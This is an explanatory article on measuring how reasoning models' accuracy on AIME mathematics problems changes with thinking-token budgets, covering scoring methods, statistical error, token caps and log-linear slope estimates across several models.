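# How accuracy on competition mathematics changes with a reasoning model's thinking budget

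## AIME problems, thinking tokens and how the scores are taken

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it gives its answer. This working takes time and money in proportion to its length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced the model o1 with a chart of contest accuracy rising with computing time. Laboratories and academic groups have since published many curves that plot accuracy on a mathematics contest against the amount of working. Most of them cover seconds to minutes of work per problem. Users now leave models running on one task for much longer, which raises the question of whether a curve measured over minutes is any guide to a run of hours. The answer depends on how the scores are produced, beginning with the test itself.

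### The contest

Most of the curves use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it as the second round of a longer competition and invites at least the top 5% of scorers on one first-round exam and the top 2.5% on the other. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, and there is no partial credit. The median student in 2026 got 6 right. Through 2026 there were two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, which researchers pool into 30-problem sets with names like "AIME 2024". The MAA has announced that there will be no AIME II in 2027, which will halve that year's supply of new problems.

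One AIME question from 2022 gives the sequence 3, 4, 5, a, b, 30, 40, 50 and asks how many pairs of integers (a, b) keep it strictly increasing while no four of its terms form an arithmetic progression. There are 276 increasing pairs. Ruling out 6 (which would complete 3, 4, 5, 6) and 20 (which would complete 20, 30, 40, 50) removes 45 of them and leaves 231. Three more pairs also fail, such as (12, 21), which completes 3, 12, 21, 30, so the answer is 228. A solver who stops at 231 scores nothing, so one way extra thinking can raise scores on this test is by giving the solver time to find such exceptions.

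OpenAI said it chose the AIME for o1 because the best models had become so good at two older tests, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), that their scores no longer distinguished them. Figures collected in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) support this. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, the conventional model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.0% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%, a gap of 13 points. On AIME 2024, they scored 26.7% and 79.8%, a gap of 53 points.

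Each AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a short program can grade it, and a blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand. Researchers also use 30-problem sets from HMMT, a short-answer tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Proof contests are harder to use. The USA Mathematical Olympiad requires six written proofs over nine hours, and somebody has to read and mark each one, so a curve with dozens of attempts at every budget takes a lot of grading.

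*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a family of training methods, reports that the 2024 AIME problems are partly present in the text that models train on, and that some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. A model that has memorized an answer needs little thinking to produce it, so leaked problems would raise scores at small thinking budgets and make further thinking look less useful than it is. Many recent models also have little room to improve. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on 30 AIME problems, and more than a dozen recent models get between 26 and 29 of them right, so a larger budget could add at most four correct answers for each.

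### Thinking tokens, single attempts and votes

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, calculates, checks and sometimes starts again. A special marker ends the chain, and the model then writes its answer for the user. The tokens before the marker are the thinking tokens. OpenAI trained o1 to use them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and reports that the model learned to correct its mistakes and drop approaches that were failing. Outside researchers can count the thinking tokens that OpenAI's models use, but the company shows users only a summary of the chain.

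The model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so two attempts at the same problem can end in different answers. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct, averaged over the problems. Suppose a model solves 10 of the 30 problems every time, another 10 half the time and the last 10 never. Its pass@1 is 50%, although a single run through the test may well get a few more or fewer than 15 problems right.

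The other common score comes from a majority vote, in which the tester samples several answers to each problem and submits the most common one. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 samples raised o1's score from 74.4% at pass@1 to 83.3%, and the earlier o1-preview's from 44.6% to 56.7%. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered, which is fairly likely with a thousand possible answers. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its errors are thinly spread, the vote will almost certainly be correct. But when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes failure nearly certain. On the biology questions of GPQA, a science test, o1 scored slightly lower with a vote of 64 (68.4%) than at pass@1 (69.2%). OpenAI also used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts per AIME problem, and o1 reached 93% with this method.

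A vote and a long chain of thought both use more compute than a single short attempt. Muennighoff and colleagues separate methods whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as a long chain, from methods whose computations run independently, such as a vote. The first kind is serial compute and the second is parallel compute. A vote over 64 chains of 20,000 tokens each uses 1.28 million tokens, but with enough hardware it takes no longer than its slowest chain. A single chain of 1.28 million tokens would take 64 times as long, but every step could build on the ones before it, which is the main reason hours-long runs are of interest.

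### From tokens to time

The conversion is a division:

time = thinking tokens / generation speed

At 100 tokens per second, 20,000 thinking tokens take 200 seconds. The large models of 2026 are generally somewhat slower than that. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and 78.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured at most 69 for Claude Fable 5.1. But the two fastest models in its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ran at 436 and 939 tokens per second.

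| Model | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 379 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (fastest setting) | 69 | 290 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 256 seconds |
| Round figure | 100 | 200 seconds |
| HyperNova 60B | 436 | 46 seconds |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 21 seconds |

Opus 5 also has a fast mode that runs at roughly two and a half times its standard speed, which would cut its time from 379 seconds to about 150.

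Waits this long are realistic. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, as taking 198 seconds to deliver the first token of an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines this delay to include thinking time. The same model took 41.5 minutes per task across the firm's whole mix of test tasks.

AIME evaluations have usually stayed far below an hour of generation, which would be 360,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tabulated the test settings of some twenty open reasoning models. For most of them, the token cap (the hard limit on length) was 32,768 tokens, or about five and a half minutes at the same speed.

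### How much of a score is luck

On a 30-problem test, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model can easily gain or lose one by chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random draws, and found a spread of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest spreads on the AIME and another small contest set. In Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), single-run scores over 50 runs of AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 70% to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini. A comparison using one run of each could therefore have given both models the same score of 70%.

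The standard error is the usual measure of this uncertainty, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a test with n problems, one attempt at each and accuracy p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy on 30 AIME problems, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either way. For MATH-500 at the same accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points.

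Two kinds of luck go into the 9.1. One is the luck of the attempt, since the same model may solve a given problem today and miss it tomorrow. The other is the luck of the paper: the contest committee could have set 30 different problems, equally hard by its own standards, that happened to suit the model better or worse. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) accordingly. If x is the model's success rate on a particular problem, σ² the variance of a single attempt at it and K the number of attempts per problem, then

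variance of the score = ( Var(x) + average σ² / K ) / n

More attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. With 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt each, 5.8 with ten and 5.4 with 64. It never falls below 5.3, the part due to the choice of problems. If a model solved each problem either always or never, the whole 9.1 points would come from the choice of problems, and more attempts would not reduce the standard error.

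*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a small model with a pass@1 of 27.7% on AIME 2024, and a spread of 2.0 points between evaluations that each averaged eight attempts per problem. By Miller's formula, roughly half the variance of a single-attempt score then comes from the choice of problems and half from randomness in the model's answers. The choice of problems alone accounts for a standard error of about 6 points. An error bar of 2 points would therefore be correct for that model's score on those 30 problems, but much too narrow for its skill at contest mathematics.

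The right error bar depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore the variation due to which questions were chosen, but someone inferring an underlying ability has to include it. Extending a curve to other problems and longer runs requires the second kind of inference. Common practice addresses only the variation between attempts, by averaging over repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek averages 64. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) uses 32 attempts per problem on the AIME and HMMT sets and four on MATH-500.

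Fortunately a curve against thinking budget is a comparison, and comparisons are easier. If the tester runs the same model at two budgets on the same 30 problems, an unluckily hard paper drags down both scores, and much of the bad luck cancels in the difference. In symbols, for scores A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the last term is large when the two settings find the same problems hard. Wang works this through for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, two models compared without pairing have to differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Matching them question by question and averaging over repeated attempts brings this down to between 2 and 4 points. Without pairing, the same calculation for a 30-problem test gives 25 points, which is more than many of the gains that people read off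 AIME curves.

Pairing does not remove the variation in how much each problem gains from extra thinking. Suppose a larger budget raises accuracy on 30 problems from 50% to 60%. If every problem became 10 points more likely to be solved, the choice of problems would hardly affect the measured gain. If instead three problems went from never solved to always solved and the other 27 did not change, the gain would still be 10 points, but its standard error would be about 5.5 points, because another AIME set might have contained one such problem or six. Wang treats the normal approximation behind confidence intervals of this kind as safe above about 100 questions, well over the 30 here. A single AIME set can therefore show fairly reliably that a model improves with more thinking, but it measures the size of the improvement much less reliably.

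This protection does not apply when comparing curves from different groups. Hochlehnert and colleagues moved scores on AIME and other contests by up to 15 points by changing only the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by as much as 8 points. A five-point gap between two laboratories' curves may therefore be due entirely to differences in setup rather than thinking.

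## What is being measured when a thinking budget is varied

Published curves plot accuracy against at least six different quantities, and the same label, "reasoning effort", can mean different things. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the phrase for a setting that the user picks before the model starts. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) uses it for groups of finished outputs sorted by length. OpenAI varied the setting and measured accuracy, so its curve is the result of an experiment. A curve made by sorting finished outputs can only show that length and accuracy are correlated.

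| Quantity on the axis | What the tester sets | What remains free | What the curve shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap | The longest output allowed | Where the model would have stopped | Effect of the cap, including lost answers |
| Prompted length | A number in the instructions | The length actually used | Effect of the request |
| Effort level | A setting the model learned in training | The length on each problem | Effect of the setting |
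| Forced length | The point where thinking ends | What the model does until then | Effect of more thinking |
| Natural length | Nothing | Everything | Correlation with length |
| Total over parallel chains | The number of chains | The length of each chain | Effect of more attempts |

### Six things called a budget

A token cap stops the model's output after a set number of tokens, while the model, problems and prompt stay fixed. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 under five caps, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Raising a cap causes scores to rise, but it does nothing for reasoning chains that would have ended under the lower cap, and for the others it may only restore a missing answer. Caps also favor models that reason briefly. On AIME 2026 with a cap of 8,192 tokens, one Qwen3 model trained with CARE, a method that favors economical reasoning,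 scored about 4 points higher than a version trained with the standard method, GRPO. Across the tests, CARE's lead tended to shrink as the cap rose, though not for every model.

A prompted length is an unenforced request in the instructions, such as to think for at most 2,048 tokens. The rest of the set-up stays the same, so a change in score is an effect of the request, but it is an effect of more thinking only if the model complied.

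Effort levels are requests that the model has learned to follow. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to respond to a keyword for low, medium or high reasoning in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's question). A higher level makes the chain of thought longer on average, but the model still decides how much to write on each problem. OpenAI's chart plots accuracy against the average combined length of the chain of thought and answer, which is a result of the setting. The model attempts every problem at every level, so the comparison is a fair test of the setting. But training may also have taught the model to work differently at each level, for example to check its results more often at higher levels, so we can't tell from the curve how much of the change in accuracy is due to length.

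To force a length, the tester ends the thinking and makes the model answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes how this works. The model draws each token at random, using a score for every token in its vocabulary. When the thinking reaches the budget of B tokens, a program sets every score to minus infinity except that of the marker that ends the thinking. The model has to produce the marker and then writes an answer from its work so far. Thinking that ends before B tokens is unaffected, so testers who want it to run longer have to block the marker, as Muennighoff and colleagues did in the s1 experiments. Forcing comes closest to measuring the effect of thinking itself, because the same model answers the same problem after different amounts of thinking. It may still understate how well a model could do with a short budget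 it had planned for.

Natural length is how much a model writes when nobody intervenes. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and was 44.4% in the longest. Models write more on harder problems and get them wrong more often, so accuracy could drop like this even if every extra token helped. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) ruled out this explanation by comparing reasoning chains for the same problem, and still found that shorter ones tended to be more accurate. But a chain can also be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to repair it. The AIME curves in *Test-Time Compute Games* have a further problem, because they leave out every output that exceeded 2,048 tokens. For comparison, the smaller gpt-oss model averages more than 20,000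 thinking tokens on an AIME problem.

The last quantity is the total number of thinking tokens across parallel chains. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports a score of 84.8% on the science test GPQA using the equivalent of 256 samples, each with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, and a learned scoring model to choose among them. That allows a total of about 16.4 million thinking tokens per question. A curve of accuracy against the number of samples measures the benefit of additional attempts, so it could rise steeply even for a model that gained nothing from longer thought.

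### Tokens allowed and tokens used

A model can use fewer thinking tokens than a cap or a request allows. The caption of Anthropic's chart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2024 first describes accuracy by the number of thinking tokens allowed per problem, then adds that Claude "generally stops short" of its budget and that the plot includes the tokens of the final answer. The image's text description refers to tokens used. Despite the caption's first sentence, the horizontal axis probably shows tokens used, because including the answer makes more sense for a count of generated tokens than for an allowance.

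Plotting accuracy against the token limit instead of the tokens used can create a plateau. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, report that Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 with limits of 16K, 32K and 256K tokens (K here is 1,024), using 8,332 tokens on average in each case. Accuracy is flat across a sixteen-fold range of limits, but the three results coincide when plotted against tokens used, so they don't show how longer thinking would affect accuracy.

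The slope also depends on whether accuracy is compared with the nominal budget or with the tokens actually used. When Zeng and colleagues raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's nominal budget from 2K to 8K, its accuracy on the same problems rose from 10% to 80%, or 35 points per doubling of the budget. Average use rose only from 2,020 to 5,163 tokens, which is about 1.35 doublings, so the gain was about 52 points per doubling of tokens used.

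The gap between the thinking budget and the tokens used is even wider when the budget is requested in a prompt. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, prompted two Qwen3 models to keep their thinking to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens and counted the tokens they used, averaging over five seeds (repeated runs with different random draws).

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
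|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B went over the limit on 82.5% of problems when asked for 256 tokens and on 15.7% when asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the request increased its thinking by 70%, and that of the larger model by 42%. Verma concludes that each model drifts toward a length set by the problem, and that asking for more thinking did not improve accuracy. The finding about length is convincing for these two models. The flat accuracy is much weaker evidence about the effect of thinking, because thinking increased much less than requested. The problems also came from GSM8K, a grade-school test on which a model that already gets nine in ten right has little room to improve, so the result does not show that accuracy would stay flat on the AIME.

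Zeng and colleagues describe their 2K limit on commercial models as a request of the same kind. xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast averaged 9,361 tokens on the AIME despite this limit. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 2,020, which is about what a hard cap of 2,048 tokens would produce if it stopped 27 of the 30 chains and the three correct ones finished slightly earlier. Gemini therefore probably also ran under a cap, and its 10% score may reflect missing answers more than poor reasoning.

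### What happens to a chain that hits the cap

When a cap cuts a chain short, the tester has to decide how to score the fragment. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates finished chains from cut ones, which gives

accuracy at cap b = F(b) × A + (1 − F(b)) × C

where F(b) is the share of chains that finish within b tokens, A is the accuracy of those chains and C is the accuracy of the ones that the cap cuts. On GSM8K with a cap of 512 tokens, A was 99.0% and C was 31.8%. With a cap of 128, C was close to zero, because almost none of the fragments contained an answer. Raising the cap increases F(b), so accuracy would climb even if A and C never changed.

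An attempt can be marked wrong even after the model has found the answer, as an example from Zeng and colleagues shows. An AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of integer pairs (x, y), both between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 51 solutions and the other 67, and both contain (0, 0), so the total is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. Qwen3-8B found the two lines early, then used most of its 8,192-token limit rechecking its work. It wrote out the correct total, began to state its answer, and ran out of tokens after the digits "11". The grading program found no answer and marked the attempt wrong. Forcing the model to stop thinking a little earlier would probably have produced the correct answer.

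Testers commonly count such fragments as wrong, search them for something that looks like an answer, or drop them. The choice affects the measured accuracy. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), accuracy on AIME 2024 was 73.2% without a limit. Dropping every output longer than 12,000 words removed 29.9% of them and raised accuracy among the rest to 80.6%. Counting the dropped outputs as wrong would have given an accuracy of 56.5% (80.6% of the remaining 70.1%), although more than half of them were correct.

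The rule used to search the text for an answer can change the score. Verma generated one set of GSM8K answers with a cap of 512 tokens and graded it with three search rules. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Zeng and colleagues published the most striking truncation figures, from a test of six models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

| Model | 4K cap | 8K cap | 16K cap | 32K cap | 256K limit | Average tokens at 256K |
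|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 20.0% | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 8,332 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0% | 16.7% | 56.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 16,463 |
| GLM-Air | 0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 22,320 |
| Hunyuan3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 26,957 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 56.7% | 90.0% | 30,755 |
| Step-Flash | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 56.7% | 90.0% | 31,432 |

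Three models score zero at 4K and between 87% and 90% with the 256K limit. Zeng and colleagues ran them with the 256K limit and afterward marked every output longer than a given cap as wrong. A zero at 4K therefore means only that none of the model's correct solutions, including the final write-up, fit within 4,096 tokens. It doesn't show how the model would score if it were stopped there. The curve counts the correct solutions that fit within each cap, so it cannot fall as the cap rises, whatever the effect of extra thinking.

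In the same study, Zeng and colleagues actually cut off the output of a small model, Qwen3-4B, at 2,048 tokens. Its AIME outputs averaged 2,048 tokens, so practically every one hit the cap, yet 10% of them were marked correct. The grading program must have found those answers in unfinished text. Under the rule used for the six larger models, they would all have been marked wrong.

Results can also be ambiguous when models are actually interrupted. *Broken Chains* (2026) gave four commercial and open models between 10% and 70% of their best token count on AIME problems. At 10%, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models scored zero, while xAI's Grok reached 83%. Gemini scored 67% with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. The paper takes this as a sign that incomplete reasoning can mislead a model. That may be right, but Gemini's score would also fall if the token limit cut off its final answer.

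A token cap can even make accuracy fall as effort rises. In Zeng and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on AIME 2025 falls from 80.0% at low effort to 43.3% at maximum effort, while average output rises from 1,074 to 1,556 tokens. No setting averages above 2,048 tokens, so the 2K limit probably applied here too. Most likely, more chains hit the limit before reaching an answer at higher effort.

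Larger caps reduce truncation but do not always eliminate it. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), four reasoning models hit the usual cap of 32,768 tokens on 7% to 11% of AIME attempts, compared with less than 1% on MATH-500. Several percent of the attempts behind a published AIME score at this cap can therefore be unfinished, and the score is much easier to interpret if the report gives the share of truncated chains.

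### The same thirty chains on two axes

Two of these measures can give very different results from the same data. Suppose a model attempts 30 problems once each with no token limit. It gets all ten easy problems right using 4,000 tokens on each, seven of ten medium problems using 12,000 each, and four of ten hard problems using 30,000 each. One tester applies caps afterwards and counts any chain longer than the cap as wrong. Another groups the chains by their natural length.

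| Tokens | Accuracy with a cap at this length | Accuracy of chains of this length |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 33% | 100% |
| 12,000 | 57% | 70% |
| 30,000 | 70% | 40% |

The cap curve rises because more of the 21 correct solutions fit under each higher cap. The length curve falls because hard problems take longer. Neither curve shows whether the model needed 30,000 tokens for the four hard problems it solved. To find out, the tester would have to stop the model at 12,000 tokens on those problems, make it answer, and count how many of the four it still got right.

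## Gains that are linear in the logarithm of thinking

The idea that accuracy climbs steadily with thinking comes from a pair of scatter plots that OpenAI published with o1 on September 12, 2024. Both plot o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME against compute. The left panel shows the compute used to train o1 by reinforcement learning, and the right panel shows the compute o1 used to think during the test. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal steps to the right multiply the compute by the same factor. In each panel, the dots rise in a nearly straight line.

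OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so the original chart does not show how many tokens any dot represents or the ratio between the highest and lowest compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used a later OpenAI version with relative numbers to confirm in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100. The dots have no printed values, but Ord estimates that accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% in the right panel and from about 33% to 66% in the left. The 80% may be a little high, because OpenAI printed a single-attempt score of 74% for o1, which it ran at its maximum thinking setting unless it stated otherwise.

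A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so on Ord's reading each doubling of thinking added about 9 percentage points to accuracy and each doubling of training added about 5. If the thinking curve ended at 74%, each doubling of thinking would have added about 8 points.

OpenAI's two higher scores for o1, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts and 93% after re-ranking 1,000, come from running more attempts in parallel rather than from longer chains of thought, so they don't belong on the thinking curve. The 93% also depends on the quality of the scoring function. If these scores were added to the right panel at 64 and 1,000 times the compute, the line would rise by less than 2 points per doubling beyond 74%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that longer thinking had almost stopped helping.

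### The formula, and a slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A straight line on a logarithmic axis has the equation

A(T) = a + b log₂ T

where A is accuracy in percentage points and T is the number of thinking tokens. The constant b is the gain per doubling, because doubling T adds exactly 1 to log₂ T. The constant a sets the height of the line. It is formally the accuracy at one token, where no one measures. Two measured points are enough to calculate the slope:

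b = (A₂ − A₁) / log₂(T₂ / T₁)

In February 2025, Anthropic stated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on math questions improves logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens it may use, and illustrated this with a rising curve for AIME 2024. The chart has no printed values, so its slope can only be estimated by eye.

Published numbers exist for a close relative of that test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the model on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the AIME format. With thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% and wrote 1,436 tokens per problem on average. With a thinking budget of 64K tokens, it scored 58% and wrote 26,990. That is a 36-point gain over 4.2 doublings, or 8.5 points per doubling, and the line is

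A(T) = −67 + 8.5 log₂ T

with T counting all the output, including the final answer. This line reaches zero at about 240 tokens and 100% at about 830,000, which would take some two hours and twenty minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second. Accuracy cannot go below zero or above 100%, so the line can only describe the middle of a curve that bends at both ends.

The slope is close to the 9 points per doubling for o1, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's figures cover only two settings, and a straight line fits any two data points, so they cannot test whether the relationship is logarithmic. The evidence for that is Anthropic's own chart. With thinking off, the model still works through a problem in its visible answer, but Anthropic may have trained it to work differently when thinking is on, and some of the 36 points could come from that rather than from longer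 reasoning.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used such a line to estimate where the improvement over the previous model came from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes Anthropic trained further to make 3.7, scored 8% on the same test with 593 tokens. The line for 3.7, if extended down to 593 tokens, would pass only about 4 points above that score. Ord therefore attributes 4 points of the improvement to better reasoning at equal length and 45 points to longer reasoning. This split depends on extending the line below its lowest measured point, toward the range where it must bend. Ord acknowledges this and reports that S-shaped curves change the numbers but still attribute much less of the improvement to better reasoning than to longer reasoning.

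The gain per doubling also depends on the test. By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 5.7 points per doubling on the hardest level of MATH and 2.5 on the science test GPQA. Longer thinking helps more on contest problems than on science questions, perhaps because a model that does not know a fact can rarely work it out.

Accuracy at a given thinking length depends on the model. In Epoch AI's data, o1 at medium effort scored 73% on the mock AIME with an average of 10,845 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 53% with 10,790. A line drawn through the scores of different models would mix such differences in skill with the effect of length, so its slope would not show how much any one model gains from longer thinking.

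### Three effort levels for gpt-oss

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (August 2025) reports AIME 2025 scores at all three reasoning effort levels, with and without tools such as a Python interpreter.

| Model | Tools | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
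| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 57.5% | 90.4% | 98.7% |

Without tools, the 120b model gained 42 points on the AIME between low and high effort, compared with 13 on GPQA. OpenAI reports "log-linear returns on most tasks", but these scores can't confirm that for the AIME because the card doesn't give the number of tokens used at each level. The model gained 29.6 points from low to medium effort and 12.5 from medium to high. These gains are linear in the logarithm of tokens only if there were 2.4 times as many doublings in token use from low to medium as from medium to high. For example, if high effort used twice as many tokens as medium, medium would have to use about five times as many as low.

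OpenAI plots token counts, but they can't safely be paired with the scores above. The AIME panel in the image that OpenAI posted has accuracy marks from 50% to 100%, and the smaller model's 37.1% would be far below the lowest mark, so the dots probably come from the runs with tools. Those runs may have used quite different numbers of tokens.

Access to tools added 22.5 points to the larger model's score at low effort but only 5.4 at high effort. Some of the gain from extra thinking on the AIME may therefore come from careful calculation and checking of cases, which a short program can do in very few tokens. If so, the slope of a curve measured without tools would not reliably predict the slope for the same model with tools.

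### Small models in 2026

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 one attempt at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026 at its default effort. It solved all of them, so more thinking could not raise its score. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28. Accuracy can still rise steeply when the baseline is no thinking at all. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna went from 25.3% with no reasoning to 96.7% at its highest tested effort. Small models have more room to improve within the normal range of budgets.

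*To Think or Not to Think* tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters at token caps from 2,048 to 16,384, on benchmarks including AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. The paper shows most scores only as points on charts, but it prints the scores at the highest cap for the versions trained with GRPO and with CARE.

| Model | Training | AIME 2026 at 16,384 | HMMT 2026 at 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
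| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 29.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CARE | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 52.6% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | CARE | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 56.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | CARE | 58.9% | 32.7% |

These endpoints limit the average slopes. The caps span three doublings and no score can start below zero, so the GRPO version of Qwen3-8B gained an average of at most 18.8 points per doubling on AIME 2026 and 10.7 on HMMT 2026. For the smallest model, the limits are 9.7 and 5.9. A test that is too hard or too easy for a model produces a shallow curve over this range, whatever the curve's shape.

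Further training shifted the whole curve of accuracy against thinking. At the highest cap, the original Qwen3-8B scored 52.2% on AIME 2026 and used 12,624 tokens on average, while the GRPO version scored 56.5% with 9,247 and the CARE version 58.9% with 8,549. Plotted as one curve, these three results would show accuracy falling as thinking grows, but they come from models with different training.

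### How well the slopes agree

The table below lists the slopes that can be calculated. The last two rows use the AIME 2025 results of Zeng and colleagues, with caps applied after the runs finished.

| Model and test | Budget measured as | Accuracy | Doublings | Gain per doubling | Points behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME | Relative thinking compute | 20% to 80%, read off a chart | 6.6 | 9 | Dots without values |
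| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OTIS Mock AIME | Tokens used | 22% to 58% | 4.2 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MATH level 5 | Tokens used | 68% to 91% | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPQA | Tokens used | 66% to 77% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Hunyuan3, AIME 2025 | Token cap, 4K to 32K | 10% to 66.7% | 3 | 18.9 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, AIME 2025 | Token cap, 4K to 32K | 0% to 83.3% | 3 | 27.8 | 4 |

On AIME-style problems alone, the slopes differ by a factor of three. Most of that gap probably comes from applying the caps afterward. If a model's correct solutions are mostly of similar length, one or two doublings of the cap make room for many of them. These curves are not straight either, so "log-linear" describes their average slope but not most of their shape. Successive doublings added 17, 40 and 27 points for Qwen3-Next-80B and 10, 10 and 37 for Hunyuan3.

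The estimate of 8.5 points per doubling for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also quite uncertain. If the whole gain came from 36% of 30 problems going from never solved to always solved, the choice of problems alone would give the gain a standard error of nearly 9 points. Over 4.2 doublings, that would be about 2 points per doubling, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 13, so the match with o1 could easily be a coincidence.

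*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) took denser measurements on two weaker models, each with 32 billion parameters, testing them on 60 AIME problems at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Their accuracy began at 28.2% and 24.8%, and each additional 500 tokens added less as the budget grew, until accuracy peaked at 12,000. Returns shrink this way on a logarithmic curve. Going from 500 to 1,000 tokens doubles the budget, while going from 8,000 to 8,500 is less than a tenth of a doubling, so at 9 points per doubling the first increase would add 9 points and the second 0.8. But returns also shrink on a curve that is leveling off permanently. Even if the average is fairly straight, the curves for individual problems may be quite different.

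### What a straight line costs

Turning the formula around gives the number of tokens needed for a given accuracy:

T = 2^((A − a) / b)

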